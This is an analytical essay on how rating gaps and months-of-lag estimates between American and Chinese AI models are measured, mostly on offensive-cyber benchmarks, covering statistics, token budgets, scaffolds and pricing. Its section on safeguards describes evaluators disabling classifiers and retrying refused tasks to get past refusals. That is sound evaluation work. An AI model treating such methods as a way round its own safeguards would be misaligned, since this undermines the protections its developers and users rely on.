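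One check is to count inversions, tasks that a lower-rated model solves and a higher-rated one fails. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses the rate of inversions to test whether results fit the 1PL model. Some inversions are normal. Two models 460 points apart should produce one on about 4% of tasks whose difficulty is halfway between their ratings. If two equally good models each have an even chance of solving a set of tasks, each should solve about 25% of them that the other fails. An evaluator should therefore publish the observed rate next to the rate the fit predicts, separately for each kind of task.

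Another check is item factor analysis, which looks for groups of tasks on which models tend to succeed or fail together. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends it to test whether a benchmark measures one capability or also reflects contamination and formatting quirks. With 35 related models, the method could miss real differences or find false ones, so it would help to add a prediction test. The evaluator would hide one benchmark's results for a few models, predict them from the rest, and publish the errors. CAISI claims that its model predicts well but doesn't give these figures.

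### Tasks that separate models unequally

The 1PL model also assumes that a given rating gap multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. The two-parameter model (2PL) instead gives each task its own slope, as Epoch AI's index does for each benchmark. In a 1PL fit, every task has a slope of 1, so a 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 14. If a task's true slope were 0.5, the same gap would multiply its odds by only 3.8. If the slope were 2, the factor would be about 200.

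Slopes vary widely. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) fitted the 2PL model to several safety benchmarks and found that the standard deviation of the slopes was between 46% and 97% of their average. If the slopes of security tasks had an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 46%, a 460-point gap would multiply the odds by about 4 for a task with a slope one standard deviation below average, and by 48 for a task with a slope one standard deviation above. Most of the benchmark tasks were not hacking tasks, and some of the variation must be estimation error, so the real differences could be smaller.

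An evaluator should publish the main gaps from both statistical models and report which model better predicts results that neither fit has used. This takes little computation. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), 159 fits of one-, two- and three-parameter models, each with about 100 AI models, took less than an hour of processor time in total. Thirty-five AI models are probably too few to estimate a reliable slope for every task, but CAISI could estimate one for each benchmark instead.

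### Related tasks

Most formulas for confidence intervals assume that each task provides independent evidence. Security benchmarks often break this assumption. All 41 flaws in ExploitBench are in the same program, V8, so a model that understands V8's memory system well has an advantage on many of them. The 489 problems in CAISI's version of SWE-Bench Verified come from only 12 code repositories.

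Miller found that allowing for the similarity of questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%.

The effect can be milder in head-to-head ratings. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared models' research proposals in 200 groups of six related comparisons. It calculated intervals mainly with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing results and refits the ratings. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons made the intervals 11% to 27% wider. The ranking was the same in all 10,000 samples.

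Even if related tasks made CAISI's published margins three times too narrow, GPT-5.5 would still clearly lead DeepSeek V4 Pro, by 460 ± 119 points, and so would Opus 4.6, by 199 ± 117 points.

An evaluator should report how it grouped the tasks, how many groups there are, and the interval it gets by resampling whole groups. For ExploitBench, that means keeping all 16 flags from a flaw together. Resampling can't show how a model would do on programs other than V8, because the benchmark contains no others.

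### The choice of weights

CAISI gives each domain equal weight, but someone else could reasonably choose different weights. The table below averages the published scores in several ways and converts each pair of averages to Elo points. As explained earlier, gaps calculated from averages are smaller than fitted ones, so the rows are best compared with each other rather than with the fitted gaps.

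| Weighting | Implied lead of Opus 4.6 over DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Five domains count equally | 60 |
| Nine benchmarks count equally | 44 |
| Only cyber and software, equally | 86 |
| Only science and mathematics, equally | −27 |

Confidence intervals don't account for differences that come from choosing what to measure. That choice matters even more for models whose ratings are close.

Weights can change by accident too. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight in their index, even though the questions stay the same. CAISI's rule limits this effect, since the cyber domain would still have a fifth of the total weight if its only benchmark were split. But if CAISI divided cyber into two domains, one for puzzles and one for exploits, cyber's combined share would rise to a third.

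Unequal weights also make a rating less precise. If a test with 285 tasks and a test with 30 questions count equally, each question on the short test has almost ten times the weight of a task on the long one. The combined score is then about as precise as one from 109 equally weighted tasks, rather than 315. A program that treats the weights as extra observations would give an interval that is too narrow.

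An evaluator should publish the main rating gaps under several reasonable weightings, and again with each benchmark left out in turn, to show how much the weights matter. Publishing the grid of each model's successes and failures on each task would let readers try their own weights. An evaluator could do this even for a private benchmark by replacing the task names with numbers, so that the grid doesn't reveal what the tasks are.

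## How much of a gap comes from the way the models were tested?

A model's rating depends on how much the evaluator let it read and write, which agent software it ran in, whether safeguards were on, and how many attempts it got. Changing these conditions can change a score more than replacing the model with its successor.

But a new test setup changes the gap only if it helps one model more than another. If a larger budget triples every model's odds of success, for example, every rating rises by 191 points relative to the tasks and the differences stay the same.

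### Token budgets

For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI ran seven models on its cyber ranges with different token budgets. Each doubling of the budget added about the same amount of progress, and AISI saw no plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, and an attacker needs no special skill to increase the budget.

Newer models also did better at a fixed budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. A 59% gain on 9.8 steps would be about 6 more steps, not far short of the 8-step gap between the two models.

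Shorter tasks show a similar effect. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That would add 364 rating points, more than GPT-5.5's 261-point lead over Opus 4.6.

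Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a small token budget can hide part of a newer model's lead. AISI cautions that this may not hold outside cybersecurity, because results from METR, a research non-profit, suggest that very large budgets help less on some software tasks.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a large effect from a smaller increase in tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon at a 50% success rate was 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

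*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the time-horizon method is a form of item response theory in which the time a task takes humans helps predict its difficulty. A longer horizon therefore corresponds to a higher rating, but how many points higher depends on how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If a model's odds of success halve each time the human time doubles, an increase in horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours is worth 212 points.

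The extra tokens may not explain the whole improvement. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, Lyptus reran the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. The model would have solved some of these on a second attempt even with the old budget of 2 million tokens, and rerunning them with that budget would show how many. The 10.5 hours also isn't comparable to Opus 4.6's horizon of about three hours, which Lyptus measured with the smaller budget.

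### Which models does a fixed budget favour?

Evaluators limit attempts in different units:

| Test | Limit per attempt |
|---|---|
| CAISI, CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench | 1 million weighted tokens |
| CAISI, SWE-Bench Verified | 500,000 weighted tokens |
| CAISI, ExploitBench | 300 messages from the model |
| AISI, short tasks | 2.5 million tokens |
| AISI, The Last Ones | 100 million tokens |
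| *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* | $3 |

CAISI's 1 million tokens probably allow a longer attempt than AISI's 2.5 million because of how CAISI counts them. An agent normally rereads its whole history at every turn, so most of the tokens it uses are text it has already seen. CAISI counts output tokens in full, unique input tokens at 23%, and total input tokens, which include the rereading, at only 2%.

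AISI seems to count tokens in full each time a model rereads them. It estimates that a run of 100 million tokens with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.19, or about 1.2 cents per million. In May 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million tokens of output, $1.74 for new input and about 1.5 cents for input already in its cache. Even allowing for later price cuts, almost all of the 100 million tokens must have been cached input.

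Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens per turn and receives 4,000 tokens of results from its tools. It would reach AISI's 2.5-million-token limit after about 32 turns. It would reach CAISI's limit after about 120 turns, having used about 36 million tokens by AISI's count. Different turn sizes would change these numbers, but the example shows why a reader can't rank budgets by their headline figures.

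The unit of the limit also affects which models do well. A token limit favours models that write concisely. A message limit favours models that do a lot in each message, because length doesn't count. A dollar limit favours cheap models. At the average cost per token in AISI's range runs, $3 would buy about 3.5 million tokens from Opus 4.6, 6.5 million from GLM-5.2 and 250 million from DeepSeek V4 Pro.

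A small budget can also make two models look equal when one would pull ahead with a larger budget. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. An evaluator who stopped both models at that point would have reported a tie.

A higher token limit doesn't always change a comparison, though. AISI matched each open-weight model with closed models of similar ability on its short tasks, using the 2.5-million-token limit. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, the matches stayed the same.

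AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* keeps the lower limit because, without it, the newest models succeed so often that their time horizons can't be calculated. The limit keeps the tasks hard enough to distinguish between models, but it also understates what the models can do. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time.

An evaluator can check whether a published gap depends on the token budget by plotting each model's success rate against tokens used. If both curves have flattened, more tokens won't change the gap much. If either is still rising, the gap applies only to the budget tested.

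### One model in several scaffolds

*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* tested ten models from seven providers on 200 puzzles from NYU CTF Bench. It compared two versions of the Linux operating system, ordinary Ubuntu and Kali with more than 100 security tools already installed. Kali raised the success rate by 9.5 percentage points, which equals 67 rating points if the rate rises from 50%, or 135 if it rises from 10%.

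A missing tool can stop a model from solving a puzzle it could otherwise solve. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) describes agents that couldn't open a puzzle's files because they lacked permission. Others used a network program that showed no reply until they had sent all their input, so they couldn't test an attack and adjust it. Some models may be better than others at working around such obstacles, in which case the gap between their ratings would partly measure that skill.

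The most useful comparison comes from Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, which runs the same models in several scaffolds. One of them, ADK React, is a simple loop with a single command-line tool. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, adds tools for searching and editing files. Neither has specialised hacking tools. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 42% in ADK React and 59.3% in Claude Code:

| Category | ADK React | Claude Code | Implied gain in rating points |
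|---|---|---|---|
| API security | 77.2% | 76.5% | −7 |
| Cloud security | 46.4% | 56.5% | 70 |
| Flaws in code | 14.3% | 36.3% | 213 |
| Web puzzles | 29.9% | 67.8% | 277 |
| Overall | 42.0% | 59.3% | 121 |

The time limit may explain some of this difference. Wiz stops every run after 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes), and Claude Sonnet 5 took 42.5 minutes per success in ADK React, compared with 14.1 in Claude Code. Those averages presumably include time spent on failed runs, since no single run could last 42.5 minutes. With a longer limit, Sonnet 5 in ADK React might have caught up a little.

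Google's Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, scored 77.2% in ADK React and 77% in Google's own Antigravity agent. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 5 is 268 rating points if both use ADK React but 145 if each uses its own developer's agent, so almost half of the larger gap comes from the choice of scaffold.

Scaffolds can matter more than a new version of a model. Tencent Xuanwu Lab's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) gives results for CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which an agent must write an input that crashes a vulnerable program. GLM-5.1 scored 68.7% in Claude Code and 84.0% in Tencent's agent, a difference of about 150 Elo points. Replacing GLM-5.1 with GLM-5.2 in Tencent's agent added only 11 Elo points. Tencent was promoting its own product, and the Claude Code score is attributed to Zhipu (now Z.ai), so the two runs may have differed in other ways.

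eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes another test in which a purpose-built agent did best. The security company Semgrep tested how well AI systems find flaws that let users reach other people's data. Semgrep's own system scored 53% to 61%, while GLM-5.2 scored 39% and two Claude Code setups scored 37% and 28%. These are F1 scores, which penalize both missed flaws and false alarms, so the Elo formula doesn't apply to them.

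*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, concludes that memory, tool rules and how an agent divides its work can affect results as much as the model does. To control for this, CAISI runs every model in nearly the same scaffold, the Inspect testing software's basic ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and using tools. For ExploitBench, CAISI adjusts the agent to match the benchmark's public version.

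Testing every model in the same scaffold stops one developer from gaining an advantage through better software, but the comparison is still unequal if one model works much better in a different scaffold, as Claude Sonnet 5 did. Running each model in its best available scaffold is closer to what a capable attacker would do, though the result then partly measures how much work people have put into the scaffolds. The fairest report would give the rating gap under both methods.

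### Safeguards and refusals

Developers of closed models train them to refuse some requests and add system-level safeguards, such as classifiers that detect and block dangerous exchanges. For its capability tests, CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards but left the trained refusals in place for every model, including the Chinese ones.

Testing with safeguards off measures what a model could do for someone who gets past them or has special access, and is the right choice for judging how far the underlying technology has advanced. Testing with safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer can get, which matters more for judging the immediate risk of misuse.

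An open-weight model has no safeguards outside the model itself unless the person running it adds them. CAISI didn't test any models whose trained refusals users had removed, so its ratings could understate what an attacker would get from an open model. The effect on GLM-5.2 was probably small, because it never refused in up to 300 turns in a separate test on ten ExploitBench tasks. But it did refuse most of 30 openly malicious requests, so the wording of a task can affect whether refusals change the score.

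Refusals can make a score useless as a measure of skill. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks.

If an evaluator counts refusals as failures, even a modest number can lower a rating considerably. Suppose a model would solve 70% of the tasks if it attempted them all, and refuses some at random:

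| Share of tasks refused | Score | Apparent loss in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 55 |
| 20% | 56% | 105 |
| 50% | 35% | 255 |

Leaving out the refused tasks avoids this penalty, but the remaining tasks can misrepresent the model's skill if it refuses the kinds of attack at which it is unusually good or bad. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused short tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), and AISI got past this with a few repeat attempts. That is fair as long as the evaluator retries only the tasks the model refused, not those it failed.

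A refusal may also be the correct response. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing cyber benchmarks for measuring how well agents attack while neglecting when they should decline. An evaluator can keep both kinds of information by publishing the refusal rate next to the rating.

### Hosting and numerical precision

The same open-weight model can perform differently depending on who runs it. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented servers instead of using Z.ai's service. It used a version with 8-bit parameters rather than 16-bit ones because Z.ai appears to offer the 8-bit version to its users. Lower precision saves memory but can introduce small errors.

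As with DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI checked for such problems by reproducing the developer's published results, this time on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics contest. Neither test would show whether small errors build up over a long attack.

The prompt's instructions can matter more than precision. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that specifies the answer format, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. That is a big change for a model near the top of the scale, where a fall from 95% to 90% lowers the rating by 130 points. CAISI doesn't make clear whether the other models received the same prompt.

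### Repeated attempts and their cost

An attacker who fails can often try again. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 succeeded in one attempt out of ten, and the best American model succeeded in seven out of ten. At those rates, if attempts are independent, Kimi K3 would need 22 attempts to have a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^22). The American model would have a 91% chance after two.

| Attempts allowed | Weaker model succeeds at least once | Stronger model succeeds at least once | Implied gap |
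|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 70% | 529 |
| 2 | 19% | 91% | 654 |
| 5 | 41% | 99.8% | 1,109 |
| 22 | 90% | almost 100% | over 4,000 |

By 22 attempts, the difference in success rates has shrunk to 10 percentage points, but the implied Elo gap has grown enormously because the odds of a nearly certain success are huge. Elo-style gaps from single attempts are therefore not comparable with those from the best of several attempts. Comparing one model's best of 22 with another's single attempt is even more misleading, since the weaker model here would appear to lead by 90% to 70%.

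Retrying helps most when a model is capable but unreliable. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places GLM-5.2 in a similar range to Opus 4.6 but finds it less reliable, so extra attempts could bring the two closer on tasks that GLM-5.2 sometimes solves. They would help little on the long attacks in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, where GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages but never finished. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

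Whether 22 attempts are practical depends on their price. AISI estimates these costs for a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range:

| Model | Cost of one run | Runs for the price of one Opus run |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 | $85 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | 71 |

In the example, the weaker model can reach a 90% chance of success for less money than the stronger one only if each attempt costs less than an eleventh as much. DeepSeek V4 Pro is easily cheap enough, but GLM-5.2 isn't. DeepSeek V4 Pro can make 71 attempts for the price of one Opus run, so it would need only a 3.2% chance per attempt to have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. It may not have even that chance on The Last Ones, where on average it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

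The price difference is also large on short tasks. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so the actual costs could differ.

Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which combines price and reliability by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. AISI and Irregular found that this cost first falls as the token budget grows, because more attempts succeed, and then rises as failing attempts use up more tokens. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical for that model on those tasks. This budget may differ between models, so testing them all with the same one can make a model look more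 expensive than it needs to be.

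## How many months of lead does a rating gap represent?

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. This lag is the time between a model's release and the release of the earlier leading model it equals. For V4 Pro, the earlier model is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

Another way to estimate the lag is to divide the rating gap by the number of points the frontier (the best rating any model has reached so far) gains per month. CAISI published no rating for GPT-5, but if GPT-5 performs about as well as V4 Pro, its rating should be near 800. GPT-5.5 reached 1260 in April 2026, eight and a half months after GPT-5 came out, so the frontier gained about 54 points a month. Dividing the 460-point gap by 54 gives 8.5 months. The two methods agree only because the monthly gain was calculated from the same two models.

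### The same gap at different speeds

The frontier doesn't rise steadily. Opus 4.6, rated 999, came out in February 2026, six months after GPT-5 and two and a half months before GPT-5.5. Measuring the speed over different periods gives very different lags for the same gap:

| Period used to measure the speed | Points gained per month | Lag for a 460-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to February 2026 | 33 | 13.8 months |
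| August 2025 to April 2026 | 54 | 8.5 months |
| February to April 2026 | 103 | 4.5 months |

These speeds are rough, because another model may have had a higher rating than Opus 4.6 in February. In every row, GPT-5.5 has 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a task, but the same gap represents fewer months when the frontier rises faster.

A developer that stays eight months behind the frontier will be 432 points behind when the frontier gains 54 points a month, and 824 points behind when it gains 103. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a gap is growing because one measures it in points and the other in months.

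A lag predicts when China will match American capabilities only if the lag stays constant. In *China's AI runs on American chips*, the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours puts Chinese models about six and a half months behind and tells its audience to expect the most powerful American capabilities from China about six months later. If Chinese models gained 40 points a month from V4 Pro's 800, they would need 11.5 months to reach GPT-5.5's rating, rather than 8.5.

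### The published estimates

Most estimates fall between four and eight months. In its July report, CAISI matched GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to a different American model in each of two fits, and the lags below are calculated from the release dates. Epoch AI estimated an average lag for open-weight models on its general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds an estimate for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, based on Epoch's Cyber ECI.

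| Estimate | Domain | Trailing model | Compared with | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five domains | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Best open-weight models since January | Closed-weight frontier | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall capability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
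| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | Closed-weight frontier | 6–7 months |

Other estimates are similar. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of four months. The summary of Lyptus Research's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts the open-weight GLM-5 behind the closed models by 5.7 months. It also says that time horizons double every 5.7 months, so GLM-5 should handle tasks about half as long as the leading models can.

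UK AISI and CAISI gave no lag in months for Kimi K3, which is sensible given how uncertain its rating is. At 54 points a month, the margin of about 114 points calculated earlier would be about two months either way.

### AISI's study of open-weight models

AISI's July 2026 study is the most detailed of these on cybersecurity. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of the 70 short tasks described earlier and compared average success rates. The tasks include finding and exploiting flaws, reverse engineering, web attacks and cryptography. AISI chose them from its full suite to compare the new models with older ones.

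On these tasks, GLM-5.2 is four months behind the closed models and DeepSeek V4 Pro is five months behind. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, places V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in the same results. On that reading, V4 Pro's lag could be five to eight months.

On the cyber range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind the leading models. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and never a leading model for hacking. DeepSeek's lag must therefore be at least seven months, and is probably more. AISI's headline figure of "4 to 7 months" excludes this result.

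AISI trusts the ranges less than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges, though results on its other ranges were broadly similar.

AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so it concluded from its new estimate that the gap had narrowed. The new estimate covers only two models, and the 2025 results come from internal tests that outsiders can't check. AISI also didn't tune its setup for the open models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag.

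AISI uses open models' lag to estimate how long defenders have to prepare before attackers can get similar capabilities in a model without safeguards. But it warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in April 2026. A four-month lag behind Opus 4.6 therefore doesn't mean defenders have four months to prepare for an open-weight Mythos Preview.

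### Which earlier model counts as equal?

A trailing model rarely has exactly the same rating as an earlier leader. Epoch AI gives the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, a score of 151.6 on its general index. This lies between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). At least four rules are reasonable:

| Rule | Lag for Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|
| Count from Gemini 3 Pro, which scored higher | 5.0 months |
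| Draw a straight line between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8 months |
| Count from GPT-5, which scored lower | 8.4 months |
| Divide the 6.1-point gap to GPT-5.4 Pro by the trend | 5.3 months |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. The choice of rule alone can change the lag by more than three months, nearly as much as the range of published estimates.

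The interval for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which, taken at face value, allows any lag from zero to more than eight months. The real uncertainty in the lag is probably smaller, because the other models' intervals are lopsided in the same way, which suggests that much of the error is shared.

Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months and an average gap of eight points, but at 14 points a year the frontier would need almost seven months to gain eight points. Epoch AI may count two models as equal when their scores are only close, which would shorten the lag without changing the gap.

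### Domain, difficulty and release dates

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four months in cybersecurity and six months overall. Epoch AI's figures instead show a larger gap in cybersecurity (six to seven months) than overall (four months). The two results may be compatible, because Epoch AI's overall figure covers January to May 2026 and its cybersecurity figure is for a model from August.

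The April advances may explain much of the change. If Epoch AI counted back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's launch on 14 August, it reached a date between mid-January and mid-February, around the release of Opus 4.6. CAISI and AISI had matched GLM-5.2 to the same model. After a big jump at the frontier, an open model can improve a lot and still fall between the same two closed models, while its lag in months grows as time passes. GLM-5.3 launched two months after GLM-5.2, which is enough to turn a four-month lag into a six-month one.

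Developers can also choose to be further behind in hacking than in other fields. The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related training data from Kimi K3.1 Pro. The released version scored 81.0% on the company's internal cyber benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. Nobody has independently verified the scores, but they imply a gap of 140 rating points, or about two and a half months at 54 points a month.

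Harder tests tend to give longer lags. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its V4 Pro matched models two months older, while on CAISI's it matched one eight months older. In AISI's study, GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on short tasks and almost seven on the cyber ranges.

But a low threshold for success, such as a first solve, can make the lag on a hard test look short. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that no publicly evaluated model had solved any task in CyScenarioBench, its collection of long attacks, by the end of 2025. Closed models first did so in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed in July. Irregular suggests that the distance to the frontier on such tasks may be shrinking. These dates mark only first successes, though, and a model that succeeds once may still be far less reliable than the leaders.

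The lead in months also depends on which release date is used. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after the launch while it strengthened the model's safeguards. Franzen reports a similar wait for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in late October with the weights due on 4 November. The launch date is better for comparing developers, but the date the weights are released matters more to defenders because attackers can't remove a model's safeguards until they can download it.

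Restricted models cause a similar problem at the top of the scale. CAISI's May chart covered only publicly released models, whereas its July results include Mythos Preview. Adding a stronger model raises the frontier and increases the gap in points, but the lag stays at four months because the date when earlier American models reached GLM-5.2's level doesn't change.

The estimates also compare different groups. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while AISI and Epoch AI compare open-weight models with closed ones. The two comparisons often involve the same models, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. They would overlap less if a Chinese company kept its best model closed or an American company released the weights of a leading one.

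### Is the gap widening?

The claim that the gap is widening comes from CAISI's chart, where the American trend line rises faster than the Chinese one. CAISI's text does not make this claim. According to its July report, CAISI fits a straight line to the models that set a new national record, starting with OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024.

When two groups' ratings rise along diverging straight lines, the gap grows in months as well as in points. If American models gained 54 points a month and Chinese models 40, the Chinese models' lag would grow by about three months a year. CAISI's statement that American models tend to lead by roughly eight months would fit parallel lines better, because the lag would then stay constant.

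The shaded band around each line shows the range of straight trends consistent with the data at the 95% level. If two parallel lines can be drawn, one inside each band, the results are consistent with a steady gap. The bands don't test whether progress follows a straight line.

CAISI's own comparisons don't show a growing lag either. CAISI matched V4 Pro, from April 2026, to an American model from August 2025, and GLM-5.2, from June 2026, to one from December 2025. The lag of the best Chinese model therefore fell from eight months to six. Part of that drop may come from the change in CAISI's tests, since the July report left out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest subjects.

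One of critics' three main objections to CAISI's results is that outsiders can't inspect some of the tasks. To estimate how much this matters, we can leave out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the two tests with unpublished tasks, and average the remaining May scores with equal weight for each domain. GPT-5.5's implied lead over V4 Pro then falls from 183 points to 138, so about a quarter of the lead depends on tests the public can't check.

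Another objection is that CAISI has an interest in the result. It belongs to the Department of Commerce, which has tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Evidence that China is falling behind would make such restrictions look effective. This is a good reason for independent checks, but it doesn't show that any score is wrong.

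CAISI committed to its May suite before seeing the results, which partly addresses the concern that the suite was chosen to fit them. But that commitment covers only one suite, so it doesn't validate a trend across reports that use different suites.

The gap looks steadier on Artificial Analysis's index, but an index of average scores can show a steady difference while the gap in odds grows. The choice of index also affects the measured lag. The blog post *how far do open weights trail the frontier* calculates the lag of open-weight models from Epoch AI's index and compares it with a chart based on Artificial Analysis's index. The lag collapses at the end of that chart, but Epoch AI's index doesn't show the same collapse. The author suspects that the chart lacks a logistic adjustment for scores near the ceiling.

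The same caution applies to a claim that the gap has almost closed. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were 3% behind on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15% earlier in the year. The latest figure compares DeepSeek's 81.1 on LiveBench with Anthropic's 83.4. If these were success rates, the gap would be about 27 rating points, or half a month at 54 points a month. That is far less than any estimate in the table above, but it comes from a single, general test.

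By November, after a change in the index's method, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag could grow to nine months if tighter security stops Chinese developers from training on American models' answers. That is a prediction, so it doesn't confirm CAISI's earlier trend.

The evidence for a lag is much stronger than the evidence that it is growing. AISI and Epoch AI, which isn't part of any government, both agree with CAISI that the lag is several months. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months and 7 points in October 2025 to four months and 8 points in May 2026, which is a small increase given how uncertain the scores are. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity had shrunk.

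### What the lag means for slowing AI down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slowed down more, he thinks, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts".

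On this view, a lag of eight months allows twice as long a pause as a lag of four. Suppose the gap is 460 points and Chinese models gain 54 points a month whatever American companies do. The lead would last eight and a half months if American companies stopped completely, and 17 months if they progressed at half speed.

Chinese progress probably depends on what American companies do. 80,000 Hours argues that China couldn't keep up without American help, and that the US has about 16 times as much AI computing power. If Chinese developers also learn from American models' answers, as many American observers believe, slower American progress would give them less to learn from, and the lead would last longer than the simple calculation suggests. The lead could also be shorter or longer than public estimates if one country's developers have stronger unreleased models than the other's.

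Some people want to increase the lead before slowing down. Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, doubts that a larger lead would make Washington comfortable with a slowdown. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she describes asking people there how far ahead the US would need to be, and none had a clear answer.

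Qian thinks the fear of losing to China comes less from benchmarks than from beliefs about Chinese advantages in talent, electricity and data. She considers many of these exaggerated or irrelevant to a short slowdown. If she is right, a better estimate of the lag won't settle the argument, because nobody has said how many months would be enough.
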